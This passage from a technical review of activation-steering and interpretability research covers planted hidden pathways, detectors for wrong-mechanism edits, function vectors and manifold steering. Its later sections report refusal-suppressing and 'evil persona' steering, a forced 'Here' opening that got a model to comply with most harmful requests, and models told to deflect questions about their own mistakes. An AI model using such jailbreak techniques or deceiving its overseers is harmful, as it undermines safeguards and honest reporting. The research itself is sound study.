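More varied prompts should help in principle, because they rule out any v₀ that is null for some prompts but not for others. When Venkatesh and Kurapath changed the topic and genre of the prompts, the differences between the steered texts stayed mostly small. The largest differences, about 0.7 standard deviations, were for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt, and they attribute these differences to noisy classifiers. They suggest that sparsity, independence between concepts or invariance across settings might identify a vector, but did not test these constraints.

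The strongest argument for comparing hidden states is that a reference state can distinguish between vectors that have the same effect on the output. Of the vectors that raise the output by 2 in the three-number network, only (2, 0, 2) turns the state for input 1 into the state for input 3. A match with the reference therefore rules out (0, 1, 0), which the output alone can't do. But (2, 0, 2) also changes the first coordinate, which the network doesn't use. The reference shows how the state changes with the input. Finding out which part of that change the later layers use takes further interventions, such as changing one coordinate at a time.

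## Can a distance tell the right pathway from the wrong one?

Adding the difference of means can activate a hidden pathway even in a tiny network. In an example from Grant and colleagues, each hidden state has four numbers and the next layer has three units. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Distance from nearest natural state |
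|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Second B state, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

Both steered states produce the answer A, one through unit 1, which is also active in a natural A state, and the other through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. The two steered states are equally far from the nearest natural state, and the steered mean equals the mean of the A states.

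As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a steered state back onto the natural ones and checking whether the effect remains. In this network, both steered states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where no unit is active. The projection therefore also cancels the edit that works through unit 1.

Researchers usually can't tell which pathway a successful edit used in a language model. In a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen address this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They can then switch the pathways off and see which edits stop working.

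### Planting a pathway

The benchmark has two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". An edit succeeds if it makes the model give the other answer.

A planted unit reads the input z of an MLP in a layer after the edit, at the last token of the prompt, and computes

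a = max(0, u·z − b)

where u is a direction of length 1. The threshold b is the largest value of u·z on any benchmark prompt plus a small margin, so the unit is zero on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the largest natural value is 4 and b is 4.5. An edit that pushes u·z to 5.5 then gives a = 1. Liu and Chen scaled the units so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation shifts the log-odds between the two answers by about 3.

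They planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions along which natural inputs vary a lot, so an edit can activate them by overshooting. The other half read directions along which natural inputs hardly vary, much like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. The output of the units takes four forms:

- Silent: new units write directly to the scores of the answers or of random words.
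- Hijack: the units drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed: the units drive 64 such neurons.
- In-range: the units drive 128 neurons, but each neuron stays within the range it has on natural prompts. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

The silent, hijack and distributed pathways are visible in the sense that individual units leave their natural range.

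Liu and Chen made about 1.4 million edits. Some replaced the whole hidden state with one from another prompt. Others added the difference of means, with α up to 5. The rest used directions from distributed alignment search (DAS), sometimes exaggerated up to fourfold or mixed with a random direction.

A success counts as wrong-mechanism if the answer flips back when the pathways are off. For example, an edit might produce log-odds of 2 in favour of "she" with the pathways on and −1 with them off. If the values were 4 and 1, the pathways would supply most of the effect, but the answer would still be "she" with them off, so the success would count as genuine. Liu and Chen call an edit pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the log-odds in favour of its answer.

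### Scores for site distances

Liu and Chen test a distance by computing its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For example, if three wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 1, 2 and 4, and two genuine ones have distances of 3 and 5, the wrong-mechanism success has the larger distance in only one of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.17.

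On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour distance and the local PCA residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway, so edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than edits that worked without one. The Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across the two tasks.

Liu and Chen suggest that wrong pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes switch the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Suppose natural states have a first coordinate of −2 for "he" and 2 for "she", and a second coordinate anywhere between −1 and 1. A genuine edit might move a "he" state to (0.5, 0), just past the boundary between the answers. A wrong edit might move it to (−2, 1.3), where a planted unit switches the answer to "she". The genuine edit ends 1.5 from the nearest natural state, and the wrong one ends only 0.3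 away.

Reversing the rule, so that edits close to natural states are distrusted, wouldn't work consistently across models. On the agreement task, the same two distances scored 0.20 to 0.26 in Qwen but 0.47 to 0.62 in the Pythia models. The scores also pool different kinds and strengths of edit, so they don't measure how well a distance would rank edits made with one method at one strength.

Distances did better when Liu and Chen included failed edits. The local PCA residual scored 0.53 to 0.84 at picking out pathway-dominated edits from all edits. This makes sense because an edit that barely moves the state usually activates nothing and changes nothing. But these scores don't apply when a researcher wants to explain a success, because the failed edits have already been excluded.

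Researchers cite closeness to natural states as reassurance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steered and patched states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original states. But natural states from different trials also had similarities of 0.997 or more in most cases, so this measure can hardly separate one input from another. Before patching, the states at two adjacent tokens had the same similarity of 0.999, yet patching at the first recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence and patching at the second recovered none. The paper reasonably concludes that a general disturbance can't explain the effect, but a hidden pathway that starts at one token still could.

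### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the edit:

1. For each answer, record the natural range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the edited model and note its answer and the log-odds m in favour of that answer.
3. Run it again, forcing each of these neurons to stay within its natural range for that answer, one layer after another.
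4. Note the new log-odds m_clamped in favour of the same answer.

The score is the loss relative to m_typical, the median size of the log-odds on natural prompts:

HPC = max(0, m − m_clamped) / m_typical

If clamping lowers the log-odds from 4 to −1 and the typical value is 2.5, HPC is 2. A departure that has no effect on later layers scores zero, because it pushes no neuron out of range.

Clamping can't detect an unnatural combination of ordinary values, so Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each layer's activity towards its 30 nearest natural examples. The table gives AUROCs among successful edits.

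| Model and task | Local PCA, visible | Local PCA, in-range | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.39 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.25 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.47 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
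| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.38 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.54 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

HPC does well on visible pathways, but Liu and Chen designed those pathways to push units out of range, which is what HPC tests for. With silent pathways, clamping sets the planted units to zero, which is nearly the same as switching them off to obtain the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these scores as a sanity check. The in-range scores are more informative about real use, but they vary widely, and no detector reliably beat chance for Qwen on the gender task.

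The exact scores are also somewhat unstable. Each score averages over configurations (combinations of settings such as layer and random seed), so a configuration with five wrong-mechanism successes counts as much as one with hundreds. When Liu and Chen pooled the edits instead, HPC's score for visible pathways in GPT-2 on the gender task fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. The local PCA residual stayed below chance, at 0.41 to 0.44. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and lowered HPC's score from 0.86 to 0.76.

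Grant and colleagues had proposed another test that measures effects beyond the edited state. It isolates the part of the edited state that lies outside the natural states, adds that part to other natural states and measures how much their outputs change. In a small artificial network, when set to catch 90% of harmful departures, it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones, compared with 93% or more for distances measured at the edited site. But in the language models, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

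### Searches that find the pathways

Liu and Chen also ran DAS on models that already contained the pathways. The table shows how many of its successes were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
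| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

DAS evidently tends to use a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's normal computation. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low shares on the agreement task to a strong natural signal.

They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions of greatest natural variance. In GPT-2 on the gender task, DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with visible pathways present, and every success was pathway-dominated. Without planted pathways, it succeeded on only 1.3%.

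As one remedy, Liu and Chen added a distance penalty to the DAS training objective to keep the later layers' MLP activity close to natural activity for the intended answer. In GPT-2 on the gender task, this reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to less than 5% for visible pathways, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the restricted search, however, at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

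### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a detector can miss, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on unmodified models and measured the share of successful edits that scored above 1, meaning that clamping removes more than a typical natural log-odds. For whole-state swaps, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in every combination of model and task, and for mean-difference edits alone it was at most 0.2%.

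This is fairly reassuring about visible pathways. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to successes known to come from the wrong mechanism, it detected 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways. If it detects at least 80% in unmodified models too, an observed share of 0.8% corresponds to a true share of about 1%.

The criterion detected at most 2.6% of known in-range pathways. In Qwen on the gender task, it detected none of 509, so finding none in the unmodified model does not show how many there are.

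More edits would not help if the check gives the same results whether or not the pathway is there. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a general form of this limit. To establish a claim about mechanism with error rate ε, researchers need at least log(1/ε)/D interventions, where D measures how far apart the results would be under the actual mechanism and under the most similar one that makes the claim false. For an error rate of 5%, they need at least about 30 interventions if D is 0.1 and about 3,000 if D is 0.001. If both mechanisms would give the same results, D is zero and no number of interventions is enough.

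The check has other gaps. It covers only neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film-review example, the excess effect came mainly through attention. The mean-difference edits also used α values of at most 5, while Shih and colleagues needed a vector 26 times as long as the typical natural change to steer one model and 77 times as long to steer another.

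The only substantial warning came from restricted DAS. When Liu and Chen excluded just one or four directions of greatest variance in unmodified Qwen, 30% to 32% of the method's successes on the agreement task and 12% to 14% on the gender task had an HPC above 1. These high-HPC successes all came from edits at the last token, which had local PCA residuals 2.5 to 7 times those of whole-state swaps at the same position. A site distance would therefore have raised suspicion here. But a whole-state swap inserts a natural state, so almost any other edit will look far away by comparison.

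Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because later layers may compensate for clamping and make the score misleading. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times with only the direction of greatest variance excluded, and none of those successes had an HPC above 1. The simplest explanation is that the model's normal signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

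There is separate evidence that wrong pathways exist in unmodified models. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a swap that would make the gender of a singular subject control whether Pythia-1b continues with a singular or plural verb, a rule English doesn't have. They let DAS apply any invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, which gave it slightly more freedom than usual. The resulting swap strongly shifted the choice of verb on held-out sentences, more than ordinary DAS did.

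In a simplified case, let a state be (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and n is −2 for singular and 2 for plural. The search rewrites the state as (g, n − 2g) and swaps only the first coordinate. "The man" is (−1, −2), which becomes (−1, 0). Inserting g = 1 from another subject gives (1, 0), and converting back gives (1, 2), the natural state for "the women". The swap has changed the number as well as the gender, but the edited state is still natural. Sutter and colleagues note that edited states may be ones the model reaches naturally, but from other inputs. HPC would probably miss this too, since later neurons could stay within their range for plural answers.

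Gender is an implausible cause of verb number, but Sutter and colleagues found a similar swap in Llama-3.1-8B for carrying the one in two-digit addition, which an interpretability benchmark had listed as a plausible variable. Removing the two coordinates involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on them to add. It isn't proof, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

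### From single edits to sets

Liu and Chen score one edited state at a time. They don't test MMD, the Fréchet distance or any other distance between sets of states. No published study appears to have tested such a measure against a known mechanism.

Their setup still shows that these measures have the same basic limit. The planted pathways lie in layers after the edit and are inactive on natural prompts. Switching them on or off therefore doesn't change the edited states or the reference states at the edited layer, so every distance between them stays the same. But some of the same edits stop working when the pathways are off, and no distance computed at the edited layer can detect this, whether it compares single states or sets of states.

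The below-chance scores are less likely to carry over to set distances. Site distances measure closeness to any natural state, while a set distance measures closeness to a chosen reference. In the two-coordinate example, the wrong edit (−2, 1.3) is 0.3 from a natural "he" state but at least 4 from any "she" state. The genuine edit (0.5, 0) is 1.5 from the nearest "she" state. With "she" states as the reference, a set distance ranks the two edits correctly. It might therefore do better than the site distances in the benchmark, although it would still penalize harmless departures.

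Pooling adds a problem that single-edit scores don't have, because a set distance gives one number for successes that use different pathways. In the small network at the start of this section, half of the successes use the hidden unit and half use a normal one.

Distances in later layers look more promising, because a pathway that has become active changes the states there. One such distance in Liu and Chen's benchmark measures how far later MLP activity is from natural activity with the same answer. It scored 0.57 to 0.94 among successes on visible pathways and 0.35 to 0.91 on in-range pathways. It did better than the local PCA residual in nearly every comparison, but usually worse than HPC.

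Grant and colleagues came closest to testing a set distance. They trained 30 alignments on their artificial classification task, then tested each on unseen classes. The earth mover's distance between edited and natural states during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. An increase of 0.1 in the distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy. This is encouraging, but the 30 alignments came from only three training objectives, so much of the relation may reflect differences between the objectives. Accuracy on new classes is also only indirect evidence about which pathway an edit used.

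Comparisons between whole networks are a looser analogy. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two sets of representations almost always supported similar accuracy when their similarity was close to its maximum, but so did many pairs with low similarity. This result is about what a representation can be used for, not the pathway a network takes.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) comes closer to testing mechanism because it trained networks to output known features. It compared the networks using representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar. Networks trained on the same features should have been the most alike, but biases in how the networks represented easy and hard features substantially distorted the pattern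 of similarity.

Researchers could use Liu and Chen's benchmark to run the missing test. They could build many steering vectors for the gender task and record the share of each one's successes that flip when the pathways are turned off. They could then check whether MMD or the Fréchet distance predicts that share, at the edited layer and at later ones. They would have to compare vectors with similar success rates, because otherwise a distance that only predicts success could seem to identify the mechanism.

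## Steering that works without reproducing natural states

A steering vector can change the output as intended while leaving the hidden states far from those any prompt produces, so a large distance from the reference states doesn't show that steering has failed. It is harder to say whether steering can still work through the intended mechanism when the distance is large.

### States that no prompt produces

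According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, almost surely no prompt could produce a given steered state. A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so it has only finitely many natural hidden states. A prompt could produce the steered state only if adding the steering vector to one of these natural states gave exactly another.

The proof treats the model's weights as random. It builds on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) that two different prompts almost surely never give the same hidden state. For any steered state and any other prompt, the squared distance between the steered state and that prompt's state is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights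 for which the distance is positive. Three theorems follow this pattern:

- If the steering vector is random, the steered state almost surely differs from the state of every prompt.
- The same holds for a difference of means, as long as each of the two groups of texts contains at least two prompts.
- Someone could choose a vector that makes a steered state equal another prompt's state at one token. At the next token, the two runs almost surely differ again.

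The theorems assume that the MLPs use a real-analytic activation function such as GELU, that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and that training takes finitely many steps. The theorem about differences of means also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a group. Chat prompts violate this last assumption because they usually begin and end with the same formatting tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, because the step of the proof that involves the last token fails only if the two groups end in different tokens.

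The theorems set no minimum distance between a steered state and a natural one, so they are compatible with the two being very close. Suppose the natural states were the numbers 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not one of them, but it is always within 0.0005 of one. Nikolaou and colleagues show that natural states from different prompts never coincide either, so failing to coincide with a natural state doesn't set steered states apart. For ordinary steering vectors and prompted references, the theorems do rule out identical states, the case in which the argument from matching states is strongest. This holds only for exact real numbers. The paper leaves to future work the effects of quantization, which rounds a model's numbers coarsely to save memory.

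The experiments used three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and steering vectors that suppressed refusal or added an "evil" persona. The SipIt algorithm was used to reconstruct each prompt from its hidden states, one token at a time, by testing every token in the vocabulary. It recovered every prompt from the unsteered states but failed at the first token of every steered prompt. This failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first state depends only on the first token. That position therefore has only one natural state per vocabulary token, and almost any shift will produce a state that matches none of them.

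Which natural states were nearest is more informative. When the researchers picked the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. So the steered states for a request to write a hacking program were closest to the unsteered states for the same request, which the model refuses without steering.

The researchers also tried to produce the behaviour by prompting, placing up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied, but its hidden states were further from the steered states than they were with no examples. The researchers conclude that the two methods work differently inside the model. That may be right, but a long prefix can shift hidden states for many reasons, and a comparison with equally long harmless examples would have helped.

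A cruder attack gives better evidence that interventions with similar success rates can work through different mechanisms. Forcing the answer to begin with "Here" made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with 93% of harmful requests, compared with 99% under steering and 4% with neither. In a version of the model hardened by adversarial training, the forced opening never worked, but steering still succeeded on 91% of requests.

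### Function vectors and the natural-scale test

Since steering almost never reproduces a natural state exactly, the next question is whether effective steering at least comes close. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating into Spanish. They built each vector in three steps:

1. Write prompts with ten worked examples of the task, and matching prompts in which the answers are shuffled among the examples.
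2. Find the attention heads whose average output on the correct prompts most raises the probability of the right answer when inserted into the shuffled prompts.
3. Average these heads' outputs at the last token over 45 correct prompts, and add them up.

The vector came from three heads in Qwen2.5-7B, where the task was turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and from one head in Llama-3.1-8B, where the task was translating English into Spanish.

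If function vectors worked by recreating the state that the correct examples produce, copying that state into the shuffled run should work too, and the vector should still work when researchers shorten it to the length of the natural change, the difference between the correct and shuffled states. Shih and colleagues measured how much each edit raised the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one, as a share of the gain from replacing the last token's state at the chosen layer and every later one. That replacement multiplied the odds by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama.

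| Edit to the last token at one layer | Length in natural changes (Qwen, Llama) | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the state from the correct prompt | 1, 1 | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, shortened | 1, 1 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, effective length | 77, 26 | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Natural change, lengthened | 77, 26 | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average natural change from other prompts, lengthened | 77, 26 | 61.3% | 8.5% |
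| Function vector for a different task | 77, 26 | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction | 77, 26 | 17.5% | −31.6% |

In the first and third rows, the intervention that ends farther from the target state has the larger effect. In Qwen, the median natural change had a length of 2.74 and the function vector a length of 210.8. Even if the vector pointed straight at the correct prompt's state, it would overshoot by 208, leaving a typical state at least 76 times as far from the target as before. The function vector still achieves more than half of the reference effect, while the copied state, at a distance of zero, achieves almost nothing.

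The shortened vectors have about as weak an effect as they would if the effect were proportional to length. For Qwen, one seventy-seventh of 54.4% is 0.7%, which matches the measured figure. For Llama, the same calculation gives 3.2%, which is within the margin of error of the measured 1.7%.

The last four rows compare directions of equal length, and the two models differ. In Llama, only the function vector had a clearly positive effect, so its direction matters. In Qwen, three other directions did at least as well, including a vector for a different task. That vector seems unlikely to have put "past tense" into the model. Perhaps adding a large vector in any of several directions weakens the influence of the shuffled examples, which would make the right answer more likely whatever the task.

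Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector quickly sets up a lasting representation of the task. If it does, the effect should survive when they subtract the vector a few layers later. For all 14 vectors they tested, drawn from four language tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late, at around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This result is hard to interpret because, if the layers in between have already changed or removed part of the vector, subtracting such a long vector is a drastic edit.

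In another test, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. Steering pushed Qwen towards the same label whichever one was correct, and it pushed Llama mostly towards the wrong label. The vectors evidently do not carry a general signal for "the correct answer".

In these experiments, Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The task, layer and strength all differ between the models, so the contrast may have little to do with Qwen and Llama themselves. The edits also affect only the last token of the prompt, although the model could represent the task at other positions.

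The steered states might also become more natural in later layers, as Heyman and Vandeputte observed for persona vectors, but Shih and colleagues did not track the states into those layers. A clamping test like Hidden-Pathway Contribution could at least show whether such long vectors push later neurons out of their natural range.

### Steering along the natural states

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, argue for staying close to natural states. They studied weekdays, months, letters and ages, concepts whose values have a known order. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they averaged the layer-28 states of Llama 3.1 8B for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. This curve, a loop in the case of weekdays, is their estimate of the natural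 manifold, the surface or curve on which natural states lie.

Ordinary steering from Monday to Thursday moves the state along a straight line, while manifold steering follows the curve of the loop through Tuesday and Wednesday. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the two days would be 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every natural state.

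The model's answers reflected this difference. Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from one day to the next. Along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far the output probabilities strayed from natural ones over the whole path, using the distance

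d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same. For weekdays, the total was 0.93 with straight-line steering and 0.34 with manifold steering. For ages it was 13.49 and 5.21. On average over the four tasks, manifold steering reduced it by a factor of 2.8.

They also searched for hidden states that would make the outputs follow a natural path. These states stayed closer to the curve than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. However, the search covered only the 32 directions in which the natural states varied most, so it could hardly have found a route through dormant directions. It therefore doesn't show that only natural states give natural outputs.

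Distance along the curve also tracks differences in the model's outputs much better than straight-line distance does. For states representing ages, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the corresponding outputs, also measured along a fitted curve. Straight-line distance had a correlation of only 0.36. In a small video model that predicts how a car moves in a valley, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.06. The second was so low because the curve folds back on itself, which brings distant positions close together. Most of the common distances between sets of hidden states rely on straight-line distances, so they can be small even when the model's outputs are very different.

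The case for manifold steering is strongest for intermediate values. Both paths start at one average state and end at another, so someone who only wants "Thursday" instead of "Monday" gets much the same result with either path at full strength. The experiments edit the model only four layers before its end, where the state already contains the answer, so a natural state there should lead to a natural output. The copied state in the function-vector experiment was just as natural but useless, because it came from a place that held too little information about the task.

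Wurgaft and colleagues did not test abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, for which nobody knows the order of the values or the shape of the curve. They also did not edit intermediate values that the model uses to compute something else, which is usually necessary to support a claim about the intended mechanism.

### Editing a value that later steps use

Shih and colleagues flipped one stored bit, an intermediate value in their state-tracking task. The model then computed the next step from the flipped value on 80% of items in one version of the task and 91% in the other.

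The state consists of two bits, x and y, that depend only on which moves have occurred, and a third bit, h, that also depends on their order. One version of the task follows the multiplication of quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. One way to write its rules for two of the moves is:

- Move Q flips x, and also flips h if x was 1.
- Move T flips y, and also flips h if exactly one of x and y was 1.

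Starting from all zeros, T followed by Q gives x = 1, y = 1 and h = 0. The opposite order gives the same x and y, but h = 1.

Suppose the model has just written x = 1, y = 1 and h = 1. The researchers edit the hidden state at the token for h to represent 0 but leave the printed token as 1. The correct next value of h then depends on both the stored value and the next move.

| Stored value of h | Next h after move Q | Next h after move T |
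|---|---|---|
| 1, as printed | 0 | 1 |
| 0, after the edit | 1 | 0 |

An edit that just pushed the model towards writing 1 would look successful if the next move were Q but fail if it were T. The move-swap control tests for this by keeping the edited value and changing the move. The model's prediction matched the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the other.

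The edit could also carry over an answer from the run that supplied the hidden state. To test this, the researchers used a hidden state from a real run that had the opposite value of h but a different next result from the one the current move should produce. In the example, they could take h = 0 from a run where the next move was T, which left h at 0, and insert it where the next move is Q. The model would then give 0 if it copied the old result and 1 if it applied the current move. It applied the current move on 80% of items in the quaternion version and 90% in the other.

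A model need not use a value that a probe can read from its hidden states. Two further models, the original and a version fine-tuned only on final answers, failed the test, and their predictions after the edit were at chance. Yet a linear probe could read h perfectly at the edited token in all three models, because the token displays h. The positive result also held in another model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

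Shih and colleagues then looked for the path from the edited bit to the prediction. In the quaternion version, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. The model's predictions without an edit stayed about as accurate, so it can apparently also get the bit another way in that case. In the other version, the effect was more spread out, and cutting four connections removed 69% of it.

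A model that worked out the original answer and then inverted it would also pass both controls. In both columns of the table, and for every state and move in the task, flipping the stored bit flips the next one. Storing a number instead of a bit could distinguish this model from one that computes with the edited value. If the number is changed from 2 to 5, the result of "add 3" should change from 5 to 8 and the result of "multiply by 3" from 6 to 15, and no single correction to the final answer produces both changes.

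A function vector built for the quaternion version produced the intended next state on 64% of new items, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the function vector was 2.2 times as long as the direct edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the direct edit used. The outputs alone therefore don't show that both edits changed the same stored value, though later layers might still turn one into the other.

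The edit with the best evidence for the intended mechanism was also fairly natural. It added part of the difference between two averages of natural states, and inserting a state from a single real run worked just as well. A large departure from natural states is therefore a reason to doubt that an edit works as intended, but it doesn't prove otherwise, because some departures lie in directions that don't affect later layers.

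### From stored bits to honesty and personas

The state-tracking test requires a variable with at least two values, a known place where the model stores it, and a later step that combines it with something researchers can change. The test also requires a rule that predicts the result of each combination. Many traits allow at least a partial rule.

A sycophantic model, for instance, should agree with whatever the user believes. Researchers could keep the question and the steering vector fixed and change only the user's opinion. The steered model should say that the capital of Australia is Sydney if the user thinks it is Sydney, and Melbourne if the user thinks it is Melbourne. A vector that only pushes the model towards one wrong answer would fail this test. The test is the counterpart of the move-swap control, but passing it would be weaker evidence because a vector for warmth might pass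 too.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test for honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. In each scenario, the system prompt describes a specific mistake the model has made, such as overlooking a security flaw in a code review, and tells the model to deflect questions about it. The steered answer counts as honest only if it discloses that mistake, which no fixed phrase could do.

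One of their methods sizes the edit by the natural states. It measures each token's position ρ along an honesty direction v of length 1. If ρ is below a boundary m between honest and dishonest answers, the method sets

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, with s = μ + ασ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the positions for honest answers. Other tokens stay unchanged. With μ = 4, σ = 1, m = 1 and α = 1, a token at −1 moves to 5 and a token at 3 stays where it is. The method doesn't reproduce the natural distribution, because every token it moves ends up at exactly the same position.

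On MASK, a standard test of honesty, the method raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a game where some players have to deceive the others to win, steering only the deceivers raised their opponents' share of wins from 49% to 95%. An edit based on the natural range can have a large effect, unlike the shortened function vectors. One likely reason is that the method acts on many tokens instead of one, so each change can be smaller.

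All of this evidence concerns behaviour. Herbster and colleagues computed the honesty direction from answers given under instructions to report truthfully or to deflect, so the edit might work by cancelling the instruction to deflect. The game makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because its rules create the incentive to lie. A test closer to the state-tracking one would keep the edit and the user's question fixed, change only the mistake in the system prompt, and check whether the confession changes with it. The 112 test scenarios vary the mistake, but they also vary the role and the question.
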